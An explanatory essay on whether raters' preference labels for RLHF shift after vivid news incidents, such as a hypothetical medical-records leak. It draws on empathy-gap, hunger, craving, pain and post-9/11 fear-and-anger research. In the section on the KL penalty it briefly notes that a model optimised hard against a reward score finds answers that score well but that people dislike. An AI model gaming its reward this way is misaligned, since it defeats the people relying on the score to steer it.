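# Human feedback collected right after vivid incidents, and what AI systems learn from it

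## How human judgments train a model, and what an incident could change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. Raters may be paid workers, experts or ordinary users. Developers collect thousands of labels and train a model to produce more of what raters choose. A label depends partly on the rater's condition, although the method treats it as a measurement of the two answers. If a striking event frightens or angers many raters in the same week, their labels may differ from those they would have given a month earlier, and the model may learn the difference.

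Suppose an AI agent working for a hospital group emails the medical records of several thousand patients to the wrong people, and the leak leads the news for days. That week, raters for an unrelated company are doing routine comparisons of answers from its own assistant. In one comparison, a clinic receptionist asks the assistant to compile a list of next week's patients, with their diagnoses, and send it to a visiting doctor. In answer A, the assistant compiles the list and sends it. In answer B, it holds the list back until the receptionist confirms the doctor's address, and suggests leaving out the diagnoses. In an ordinary week, 60 raters in 100 might prefer A, because the request is normal and B wastes time. In the week of the leak, perhaps only 40 do. These are post-incident labels, meaning labels that raters give while a striking event is fresh in their minds.

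### From a label to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training into three steps. First, developers train a language model on example answers until it can follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. Finally, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Raters don't judge answers in this last step, and the reward model often scores answers to prompts that no rater saw. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this type, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the optimisation.

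The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it hard enough will find answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. In symbols, they look for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, E is the average over the answers the model gives, π_ref is the model as it stood before this step, and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have drifted apart. The developer sets β. A large β holds the model close to where it began, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue the score, along with any error the score contains. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model from the labels directly, but the labels themselves are the same.

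To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 0.41 in A's favour gives 60%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

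Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores from the raters' known choices. For each label, the algorithm computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. With A ahead by 0.41, a rater who picks A adds 0.51 to the total penalty and a rater who picks B adds 0.92. If 60 of 100 raters pick A, the total is lowest when the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If only 40 pick A, the best-fitting gap is −0.41, and the reward model favours the assistant that checks first. A real reward model fits thousands of pairs at once and will match any one of them only roughly. The formula has no term for the date, the headlines or the rater's mood, so whatever changed those 20 raters' choices affects the scores as if it were a difference between the answers.

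Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between scores. If a leak made raters equally harsher on every answer, paired comparisons would stay the same, but ratings given to one answer at a time, such as on a five-point scale, would fall. An incident alters preference labels only if it changes how answers compare with one another, for example by making raters value caution more relative to speed.

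Incidents that affect human raters could still influence training, even though developers now generate much of their training data with other models. Lambert writes that academic work finds machine-made preference labels perform comparably to human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a judging model that has already absorbed a slant could also pass it on to the next model without any human rater taking part.

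### Hot states, cold states and the source of an emotion

A person under strong emotion, pain or craving is in a hot state, and a calm person is in a cold state. A rater who has just watched an interview with a patient whose psychiatric history was leaked to an employer reads the receptionist's request in a hot state. In a quiet month, the same rater reads it in a cold state. People in either state tend to misjudge what they would want or do in the other, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. The manager who wrote the labelling instructions while calm may not have foreseen how much a leak would make raters want a check before every message. The alarmed rater may not foresee how soon an assistant that keeps asking for confirmation becomes a nuisance. A rater's state also includes attention and tiredness, and someone who stayed up late following the story may simply label carelessly.

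The source of the emotion also matters. Integral emotion comes from the thing being judged, as when a rater reads answer A, pictures the diagnoses arriving in a stranger's inbox, and fears what that answer would do. Incidental emotion carries over from something else. The same rater, still angry with the hospital group, moves on to two drafts of a letter to a landlord and picks the harsher one, though the leak has no bearing on the letter. Incidental emotion should not influence a label, but integral emotion may be a response to a real defect in the answer. Many post-incident labels will fall somewhere between the two, because the fear comes from one company's agent and the judgment concerns another's. Whether that fear is relevant depends on whether the two systems share the fault, which the rater can seldom know.

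Drawing on decades of survey and decision research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often don't know what they prefer until someone asks, and then form a preference from whatever considerations are salient. This would explain how a passing state can affect a label. For example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate, though the facts are identical. In the week of the leak, misdirected records are highly salient. Ghafouri and colleagues think that raters probably do hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. An incident should therefore have most effect on close calls, such as the receptionist's request, and little on a choice between a correct sum and a wrong one.

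### No direct test so far

To test whether an incident changes what AI systems learn, a developer could give the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions, to comparable raters in the week after an incident and in a calm period. The developer would then train a reward model on each set of labels and compare the resulting AI systems. No published study appears to have done this, or even compared the labels, as of a search in December 2026.

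Ordinary records are a poor substitute for measuring a rater's state directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often carry timestamps but identify the rater less reliably and usually include no such measure. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people disagree when they label offensive language, mentions mood among the influences that may not be practically and reliably measurable. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists the drift of labels over time as a common error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, which would reveal a change but not explain it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk come closest to the question in theory, but they address months of strain among workers who handle distressing material, not one week of bad news. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and they say that the size of any effect in real systems is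 unmeasured.

The closest experiment, *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), changed what raters had in mind just before they labelled. It recruited 104 people to rate short posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harmfulness. Sixty of them first read a short scene on the same theme, such as a town hall meeting about housing for migrants, and discussed it with a chatbot that drew out their own experience. The program turned the conversation into a first-person account, which remained available while they rated the posts. The other 44 went straight to the posts. The chatbot group gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the others, and called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5%. The increase was larger among people whom the researchers had not recruited for direct experience of the subject, which suggests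 that a leak need not have affected raters personally to change their labels. Agreement between raters also fell, so a developer who watched only the agreement figures would have seen noisier labels and could have missed the rise in the average.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to post-incident labels. Participants rated single posts, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not apply to their ratings, and the experiment did not follow an incident in the news. The researchers wrote the posts to be ambiguous and describe their effect sizes as an upper bound. They also acknowledge that participants may have guessed the study's purpose and answered accordingly. They think the drop in agreement is evidence against this, though agreement could also drop if people acted on the same hint to different degrees. The experiment does make it plausible that bringing a subject to mind minutes before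 labeling can push many people's labels the same way.

### Five questions to ask of each case

There is no direct test, so the evidence has to come from related fields, from studies of patients, survey respondents, people who have watched a machine fail, and people who label data for other purposes. These cases differ so much that comparing them requires a common set of questions.

1. Does the event change judgments at all? Labels can change after a leak for duller reasons. The company may rewrite its instructions, users may send in more medical prompts, or a new version of the model may be writing the answers. A case is worth more when the people and the items stay the same and only the event differs.

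2. In which direction do they change? Greater caution is the obvious guess, but it is a guess. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under strain will reward answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, and that models trained on their labels will lean towards support over refusal when a user hints at suicide. Direction also matters because the same change can help in one place and harm in another. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes, people may prefer a cautious answer where safety is critical and dislike it in casual conversation.

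3. Does the change occur in many raters at once? If one rater turns cautious while another turns careless, the errors largely cancel as labels accumulate. A shared shift, a change that goes the same way in many raters, survives the averaging however many labels the company buys. News is well suited to producing one, since it reaches every contractor's staff on the same morning.

4. How long does it last? Lambert describes vendors who deliver preference data in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, with the early batches serving partly for calibration and more likely to end up discarded. A change that fades in a few days might spoil part of one batch, and would do more damage in the fifth week than in the first. Waiting is not always possible, because vendors schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead. And the raters' recovery does nothing for a model already trained on their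 labels.

5. Is the changed judgment worse informed, or better? Heat is no proof of error. The raters who preferred answer A in the ordinary week may never have considered that an agent could send a file to the wrong address, and the leak taught them that it can. It may equally have left them with an exaggerated idea of how often this happens. Ghafouri and colleagues draw a useful line here, between judgments that vary because people weigh legitimate considerations differently and judgments that vary with things a model should not learn, such as the order in which the answers appear. One practical check is to ask again once the emotion has passed, with the facts of the leak in front of the rater. Someone who still picks B has probably learned something from it.

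## Childbirth, hunger and pain: the same choice made calm and not calm

One way to learn how a state affects people's judgment is to ask them the same question in and out of that state. Childbirth allows this because the timing of the pain is roughly predictable. In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked 18 women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia, about a month before labour, during its stages, and a month after the birth. Before labour, they leaned towards avoiding anaesthesia. In active labour, when contractions are strong and close together, their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, they had shifted back. The women's answers before labour predicted their answers afterwards, but their answers during active labour did not.

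The same women answered the same question throughout, so a change of participants cannot explain the shift. Most of them shifted in the same direction, so averaging the answers of 18 women in active labour would not have recovered what they wanted when calm, even with a much larger sample.

The study included only 18 women, so each accounts for almost six percentage points, and an estimate that half of all women prefer something would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The shift is fairly reliable, since each woman is compared with herself. The finding about prediction is weaker. With 18 women, a correlation must exceed about 0.47 to pass the usual test of significance, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation between the answers in active labour and the later ones. No direct replication appears to have been published.

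The agreement between the women's two calm answers doesn't show that labour distorted their real preference. If being calm and being in labour each bring their own preference, two calm answers will agree whether or not they are the better ones. A woman answering a month after the birth may also have forgotten how bad the pain was.

### Why people in one state misjudge the other

Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversals by the way people discount the future. On this view, the weight people give an event falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that, so pain a month away counts for little but counts for much more as it gets close. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, objected that if nearness were the cause, some women should have changed their minds in the days before labour, and none did. Women who had given birth before also reversed their choice, so ignorance of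 the pain cannot be the whole explanation. With so few women, neither observation is secure, but together they suggest that being in pain affects the choice more than expecting pain soon.

Loewenstein attributes such reversals to visceral factors, which include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, craving, pain and emotion. These change faster than tastes do, depend on outside circumstances, and don't permanently change a person's character. A visceral factor that someone feels now has a disproportionate influence on behaviour and can crowd out almost every other goal. People give too little weight to visceral factors that they will feel next month, felt last month, or see in somebody else. This is how he explains the hot-cold empathy gap, in which a calm person knows that labour hurts but can't imagine how intense the pain is, and a person in pain gives little thought to what will matter when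 the pain is over.

Not all of this influence is error. Loewenstein observes that people often respond to mild fear with sensible precautions, and that fear causes panic or paralysis only when it is stronger. A rater unsettled by a news story is in a much milder state than a woman in labour, so we can't use the size of the childbirth shift to estimate the size of any shift in preference labels, though the mechanism might be the same.

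Loewenstein also expects a strong state to affect only some choices. He suggests that a hungry person becomes short-sighted about food but would probably choose as usual between money now and money later. If fear works the same way, a leak of medical records should change how people label comparisons about privacy, but not most other comparisons.

Loewenstein also applied the idea to publicised incidents. Reports that Audi cars had suddenly accelerated cut the company's sales, although the cars were comparatively safe. Psychologists usually explain such reactions through the availability heuristic, in which people overestimate the likelihood of a vivid event because it comes to mind easily. Loewenstein adds that a vivid image also produces a stronger emotion, even in someone who has the probability right. In the week of a leak, accurate figures on how rarely an assistant emails the wrong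 person would correct a rater's mistaken estimate, but they would do less for a rater who already knows the figures and still recoils from the answer that sends the list at once.

### Choosing next week's snack

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) looked for the same gap in ordinary hunger, a less extreme case than labour. The researchers offered employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. Each person chose in advance between healthy snacks (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (crisps, coated nuts and chocolate bars). The researchers approached some people just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and promised delivery at one of those two times, which made four groups of 50. The table gives the share of each group that chose an unhealthy snack.

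| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery just after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose just after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, but not fully. Among those who would be hungry at delivery, the share choosing an unhealthy snack was 22 points lower if they had just eaten when they chose. Among those who would have just eaten at delivery, it was 16 points higher if they were hungry when they chose. The gap therefore appeared in both directions, and its size did not differ reliably between them. (The counts in the paper imply figures about two points different in two of the four groups, which changes nothing of substance.)

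The researchers used time of day as a proxy for hunger, but people are also more tired at half past four than after lunch, so tiredness may account for some of the difference. This hardly matters to a developer, because everyone in an office gets hungry and tired at about the same hour, and time of day alone could shift all their feedback slightly in the same direction.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, express the pattern as a formula. Projection bias is their name for the tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In its simplest form, a prediction is a weighted mix of the two:

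ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume, s is their state when they consume it, and s′ is their state now. The function u gives how much they value c in a given state, and ũ is their prediction of that value. The weight α ranges from 0, where the person predicts perfectly, to 1, where they assume they will always feel as they do now.

The snack figures allow a rough estimate of α. Suppose that the percentages measure the taste for unhealthy snacks, and that people choosing for the same state they are already in reveal their true taste. That taste is then 78 when hungry and 26 after lunch. People who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry afternoon came out at 56, so

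56 = (1 − α) · 78 + α · 26

which gives α = 22/52, or 0.42. For hungry people choosing for a time after lunch, the same calculation gives 16/52, or 0.31. Present appetite thus supplied between three and four tenths of the prediction. This is only an illustration, because the share of people who choose a snack is not a measure of how much any one of them would enjoy it. Loewenstein and colleagues also warn that a single α for every kind of state is too simple for general use. And they know of one possible exception to the assumption that people at least foresee the direction of a change: people expect to get used to noise, and tend to become more irritated by it.

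The formula suggests what might happen if a developer told raters to ignore the news and label as they would in an ordinary week. In the clinic receptionist's case, the score gap in favour of sending the list at once was 0.41 in a calm week (60 raters in 100) and −0.41 in the week of the leak (40 in 100). If α is 0.4, an alarmed rater who tries to recover the calm judgment arrives at 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × (−0.41), or about 0.08, which corresponds to 52 raters in 100. The instruction would remove 12 points of the 20-point shift. Nobody has measured α for preference labels, so the amount is a guess, but the formula gives a reason to expect such an instruction to fall short.

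Loewenstein and colleagues also show how errors that look symmetrical can add up. People overvalue a durable item on days when it appeals to them and undervalue it on days when it doesn't. If they have only one chance to buy, they are as likely to err one way as the other. But when they have many chances and can't easily return the item, they buy too much, because a single day of strong appeal is enough to lead to a purchase. A developer who commissions extra labels whenever an incident causes alarm, and never discards them, would similarly accumulate judgments made in alarm.

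The estimate of α assumed that people reveal their true taste when they choose for a state they are already in. Read and van Leeuwen's results from the day of delivery make this doubtful. They let everyone choose again, and between 62% and 82% of the people in each group who had picked a healthy snack in advance now took an unhealthy one. Almost nobody switched the other way. Overall, about half the participants had chosen an unhealthy snack for the following week, but about five in six took one when it was in front of them. Even people who were equally hungry on both occasions changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen attributed this to the pull of immediate pleasure. This effect is separate from the empathy gap, since people who were equally hungry both times could predict their later appetite from their current one. Raters resemble the people choosing in advance, because they don't have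 to live with the answer they pick.

The first choice also influenced the second. Many participants felt they ought to take the snack they had originally named, and the researchers had to assure them they could have any snack. The groups that had chosen unhealthy snacks most often in advance still chose them most often a week later. If a developer asks raters to repeat their labels after an incident has passed, some may repeat their earlier answer to be consistent, and the comparison will then understate how much their judgment has changed.

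Exact repeats of the experiment are hard to find, but Loewenstein and colleagues cite other research in which hungry shoppers bought too much food. They also list studies of thirst, fear, pain and heroin craving that fit the same pattern.

### Smokers and the price of waiting

If inexperience is the only reason people misjudge their future wants, heavy smokers should predict their cravings well. Sayette and colleagues (2008) tested 98 smokers in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*. All of them smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting, according to Cancer Research UK's *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings* (2008).

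*Trouble Quitting?*, the University of Pittsburgh's announcement of the results, describes the procedure. One group went without cigarettes for 12 hours before the first session and then held a lit cigarette without smoking it, which made them crave one. A second group smoked right up to the session and held no cigarette. At that first session, both groups named the smallest payment they would accept to delay smoking for five minutes during a second session, when everyone would be craving a cigarette. At the second session, after 12 hours without smoking and after holding a lit cigarette, they could revise their price. A third group attended only the second session, as a comparison.

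Nearly half of the smokers who had set their price while calm now asked for more, compared with only a quarter of those who had set it while craving. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference is some seven or eight people, so the evidence for this tendency is suggestive but not overwhelming. The gap does seem to persist despite long experience, as it did among the women who had been through labour before. In a Social Science Space interview, *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), Loewenstein said that people don't seem to learn from these swings however often they go through them.

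Later research on craving gives some support to the idea that a state affects only some choices. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (2022) covers experiments in which smokers went without nicotine and then chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. They became more impatient about money in some experiments but not in others, including several with no more than a few dozen participants. One study of 28 smokers found a clear effect when the money was hypothetical and none when it might be real. The largest study listed, of 128 smokers, found a very small effect. The 2008 experiment concerned the value of a cigarette, so these studies do not repeat it, but they suggest that craving has a weaker and less reliable effect on choices unrelated to smoking.

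That result should make us cautious about raters too. Hunger is directly relevant to choosing a snack, as craving is to choosing a cigarette and pain is to choosing an anaesthetic. The closest parallel is a rater who fears leaks and is judging an answer that could cause one. Whether fear or anger about one thing changes judgments about something unrelated is a separate question, with its own evidence.

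### When the calm judges are mistaken

The smokers already give some reason to doubt that the calm answer is the considered one and the other a lapse, because the calm smokers mispredicted what they would want. Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) tested this assumption on a moral and legal question in *What Constitutes Torture?*. Most laws define torture by the severity of the pain it causes, and the people who have to estimate that pain are usually comfortable.

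In four experiments, participants judged how painful an interrogation method was and whether it amounted to torture, some while feeling a mild version of the same discomfort. According to *Crossing the Line* (2011), Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, these participants held an arm in ice water or stood outdoors in a Chicago winter when judging exposure to cold. They judged sleep deprivation at the end of an evening class after a full day's work, and solitary confinement after a game in which the other players shut them out. In every experiment, people in discomfort rated the method as more painful and were more likely to call it torture than those at ease.

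People who had felt the pain of ice water only minutes earlier judged interrogation by cold no differently from people who had never felt it. Those who judged it with an arm still in the water could probably guess what the researchers expected, but the people whose pain had stopped had received the same hint about the study's purpose, so guessing is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups. Loewenstein concluded that having felt a pain in the past does not equip anyone to judge it, because the understanding is lost when the pain stops.

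The difference could arise because people in pain overestimate the suffering, comfortable people underestimate it, or both. Nordgren and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment and concluded that comfortable people underestimate it. This is plausible because someone with a cold arm is a little closer to the experience being judged, but a few minutes of mild discomfort are very far from an interrogation. Whether a method counts as torture also depends on where the law should draw the line, which measuring pain can't settle. The experiment is therefore good evidence that comfortable people misjudge the pain, but weaker evidence that people in discomfort are correct about which methods count as torture.

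No direct repeat of the interrogation experiments appears to have been published either. The closest study is *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments* (2015), in which students at a Chinese university judged moral scenarios with or without pain from ice. Those in pain were more sympathetic. Because the participants in pain in the first experiment might have been more empathetic to begin with, a second experiment, with 120 students, measured empathy beforehand. The result is consistent with the interrogation experiments, but the students were not judging interrogation methods, and more sympathetic judgments are not necessarily more accurate.

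Calm people can also overestimate suffering. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a comparison of healthy people and patients on dialysis, in which a machine regularly cleans the blood because the kidneys have failed. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while the patients rated it 0.56. The healthy people seem not to have foreseen how much patients adapt. People in hot states make mistakes too. Smokers at the height of a craving tend to believe it will keep getting worse until they smoke, but cravings usually fade.

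These findings weaken the earlier suggestion to ask a rater again once the emotion has passed, with the facts of the leak in view. If the rater goes back to the quick answer, it may be because the alarm had exaggerated the danger, or because the rater has lost a sense of how bad the harm would be, as participants in the interrogation study did within minutes. The facts alone may not restore that sense.

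### Deciding which state should count

An empathy gap shows that people in two states disagree, but deciding which of them is right requires a standard independent of both. For some questions, that standard can be a fact. For example, a developer can count how often an assistant sends a file to the wrong address and compare the count with what alarmed and calm raters believe. There is no such fact to check when people choose between two good things, such as a quick answer and a careful one.

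Read and van Leeuwen start from a different standard, that the preferences people will have when the consequences arrive are the ones that should matter. This works well for snacks, since someone who will have just eaten when the snack comes should choose by the appetite they will have then. It doesn't clearly settle the choice in childbirth, because the pain comes during labour and other consequences last into the calm months after it. The women in active labour knew something about the pain that they had not appreciated a month earlier, but they were probably thinking less about everything else.

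Preference labels affect people other than the rater, so the rater has to predict what someone else will want. People do this poorly even when no strong emotion is involved. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to part with it, while people without one would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Although the researchers paid them for accuracy, each group adjusted only roughly halfway from its own valuation to the other group's.

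Most receptionists who ask an assistant for a patient list are calm and busy, which is a reason to trust labels collected in an ordinary week on how much checking users will tolerate. The patients on the list don't use the assistant, but they would be distressed if their diagnoses reached a stranger. A rater who has just followed the news of a leak may judge that distress better than a calm colleague would, but may still overestimate how often such leaks happen.

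## Fear and anger after 11 September 2001, and the attempts to repeat the effect

The women in labour, the hungry office workers and the smokers were all making choices directly related to what they felt. An alarming news story, however, may frighten and anger people at once, and those feelings may also affect their judgments about unrelated things. In the best-known experiment on such reactions, fear and anger about the attacks of 11 September 2001 pushed Americans' estimates of danger in opposite directions. Attempts to show that emotion also carries over to unrelated judgments have been much less successful, and a very large recent one found no effect.

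### A national experiment two months after the attacks

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, conducted in November 2001. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the procedure. A polling company invited a random sample from its national panel, and people answered at home through a television connected to the internet. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an anger, fear or sadness group. People in the anger group wrote about what made them most angry about the attacks, in enough detail that a reader might get angry too. They then saw a picture and heard an audio clip about people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks. The fear group wrote about what made them most afraid, and their clip was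 about the threat of anthrax and bioterrorism. The sadness group's clip was about a pregnant widow whose husband had died in the World Trade Center.

Everyone then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that each of eight events would happen in the next 12 months, first to themselves and then to the average American. Five of the events related to terrorism, including being hurt in an attack, travelling less than usual, and taking antibiotics against anthrax. The other three were catching flu, being the victim of a violent crime other than terrorism, and dying from any cause.

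Fear increased people's estimates of risk and the precautions they planned, and anger reduced both. Lerner and colleagues found the same pattern for the fear and anger that people already felt before the survey. Vedantam (2003) reported in *More Afraid Than We Should Be*, for the Washington Post, that fearful people tended to support conciliation, such as better ties with the Muslim world, while angry people preferred measures such as deporting foreigners without valid visas.

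Whatever their emotion, respondents greatly overestimated the danger. On average, they put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. The respondents were a cross-section of Americans, so the two figures describe the same population and can't both be right. Even the lower one would have meant about 57 million people affected within a year. Angry respondents gave lower estimates than frightened ones, so they were closer to the truth, although nothing suggests that they knew more. A change of mood can reduce an error by accident, so a developer can't tell from the direction of a shift in labels whether raters have learned something.

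The prompts changed people's feelings only a little. *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* (Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, 2006) reports that anger averaged 5.40 on a scale from 0 to 8 in the anger group and 4.82 in the sadness group. The paper's test statistics imply a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary around their average. Americans were already angry, and the prompts mostly influenced which feeling was most prominent.

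After this small prompt, the groups wrote very different answers. In the anger group, 73% named at least one cause of the attacks, usually the terrorists, compared with 33% of the sadness group and 37% of the fear group. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording. Asking people why something makes them angry invites them to name a culprit, and the researchers counted the causes named in answers to that question.

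Women gave higher estimates of risk than men. Differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap, since women tended to respond with more fear and men with more anger. Two groups of raters who follow the same story could therefore diverge in their estimates of risk, and the make-up of a labelling workforce might influence whether its labels shift toward higher or lower risk after an incident.

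The experiment had no neutral group, because the researchers thought it impossible to evoke neutral feelings about the attacks. The results therefore show that fear led to higher estimates than anger did, but not how much either emotion changed people's estimates from what they would have been when calm. The clips also differed in content. The fear group heard a warning about anthrax and then estimated, among other things, their chance of needing antibiotics for it, so some of the difference between the groups may have come from the reminder rather than from fear. People's existing emotions were related to their estimates in the same way, which is some evidence against this explanation, but people who were already afraid may have had other reasons to expect an attack.

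The researchers surveyed Americans again in late 2002 and reported the results in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005). According to a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005), people now thought attacks less likely than they had a year earlier. The researchers again heightened fear, anger or sadness, and again frightened people were more pessimistic and angry people more optimistic. This shows that a reminder could still make people's judgments diverge long after the attacks. Because the researchers evoked the emotions afresh, it does not show that the emotions of 2001 had lasted a year.

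People also remembered their 2001 estimates as more optimistic than they were. Those made angrier in the second survey recalled more optimism, and those made more fearful recalled more pessimism. A rater who tries to explain in a calm month how a leak affected their labels may be just as unreliable, so a developer who wants to understand that effect should keep the original records.

### Certainty, control and responsibility

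The usual explanation for the split is the appraisal-tendency framework, which the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed in 2000. An older view classified emotions only as pleasant or unpleasant, so it predicted that fear and anger, both unpleasant, would make people more pessimistic about whatever they judged next.

Lerner and Keltner started from the appraisals that accompany an emotion. A person judges how pleasant a situation is, how much effort and attention it will need, how certain they are about it, how much they can control it, and who is responsible. Fear and anger differ on the last three. A frightened person doesn't know what will happen and feels unable to influence it, while an angry person is sure of what happened, blames somebody else, and feels able to act.

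The framework's next assumption is that people keep applying these appraisals to new judgments until the problem that caused the emotion is gone. Risk estimates depend heavily on how certain and how controllable the outcome seems, and fear and anger differ in both respects. Frightened people should therefore see more danger, and angry people less.

The same reasoning leads to two predictions that the older view does not make. Angry people should judge risk much as happy people do, because both feel certain and in control. Emotion should also matter most for ambiguous events, such as a heart attack, which depends partly on habits and partly on luck. Lerner and Keltner (2001) reported support for both predictions in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*.

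Suppose the clinic receptionist asks an assistant to send a patient list to a visiting doctor. In the week of the leak, a frightened rater would notice that nobody has confirmed the doctor's address and would choose the answer that holds the list back. An angry rater's choice is harder to predict. Anger should make another leak seem less likely, which favours sending the list at once. But anger also prompts people to look for someone to blame, and an assistant that emails diagnoses without checking resembles the one in the news. The framework predicts how anger changes an estimate of risk, but a preference label also partly reflects the rater's judgement of how the assistant behaved. If frightened and angry raters move in opposite directions, their shifts will partly cancel in the average.

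### What survived in the replication

Lerner and Keltner's first three studies compared people by how prone they were to fear or anger in general. Two of them were small, with 75 and 118 participants, and some of their results met the usual threshold for statistical significance only in tests for an effect in the predicted direction. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated these studies as a registered report, for which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect data. They recruited 780 American online workers and measured how prone each was to fear, anger, happiness and hope. Participants then rated their chances of experiencing 23 life events, compared with other workers of the same age and gender. They also chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in an invented pandemic.

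Lu and colleagues found support for the framework in people's overall optimism and in their optimism about good and ambiguous events, but not in their optimism about bad events or their choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. The table gives figures from a 2024 manuscript of the study. Each number is the change in a person's rating associated with one more point on the anger or fear scale, holding the other emotions constant. Positive numbers mean more optimism or more willingness to gamble.

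| | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about good events | +0.68 | −0.19 |
| Optimism about ambiguous events | +0.51 | −0.36 |
| Optimism about avoiding bad events | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Willingness to gamble | +0.42 | −0.08 (may be zero) |

The results for bad events matter most for post-incident labels, because a rater who thinks about a leak is thinking about something going wrong. For bad events, anger and fear were both associated with pessimism, as the older view predicts. The two emotions differed most for good events, such as winning recognition or marrying someone wealthy, and for ambiguous events, with a gap of 0.87 in both cases.

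In the manuscript's data, people prone to anger also tended to be prone to fear (a correlation of 0.54). Angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall (a correlation of −0.15). Anger was associated with greater optimism only when the calculation compared people who were equally fearful and equally happy. Few raters who have just read about a leak will be angry without also being worried, so the framework's prediction for anger alone may apply to hardly any of them.

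Lu and colleagues left out Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, which induced fear and anger in participants, because they wanted to confirm the associations between emotion and judgment first. Their replication therefore covers people who tend to be fearful or angry, and does not test whether making someone afraid or angry changes the judgments they make next.

### From one matter to another

For that question the literature offers hundreds of experiments on incidental emotion and several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The most encouraging, by Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), combined 136 effect sizes and found that fear went with more caution about risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a gap of

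d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations between the group averages, which comes to 0.45 here. That would be enough to matter in preference labels. But the average mixes experiments that induced fear with studies of people who were already fearful. Someone who has been anxious for years may avoid risks for reasons that ten minutes of fear would not reproduce, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of a passing scare.

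Moral judgment is closer to what raters do than gambling is, but the evidence that unrelated emotions affect it is weaker. Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled experiments testing whether feeling disgusted, for instance by a bad smell in the room, makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly, as many psychologists had come to believe. They found a small effect, which disappeared once they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print studies that find something and of researchers to shelve those that don't.

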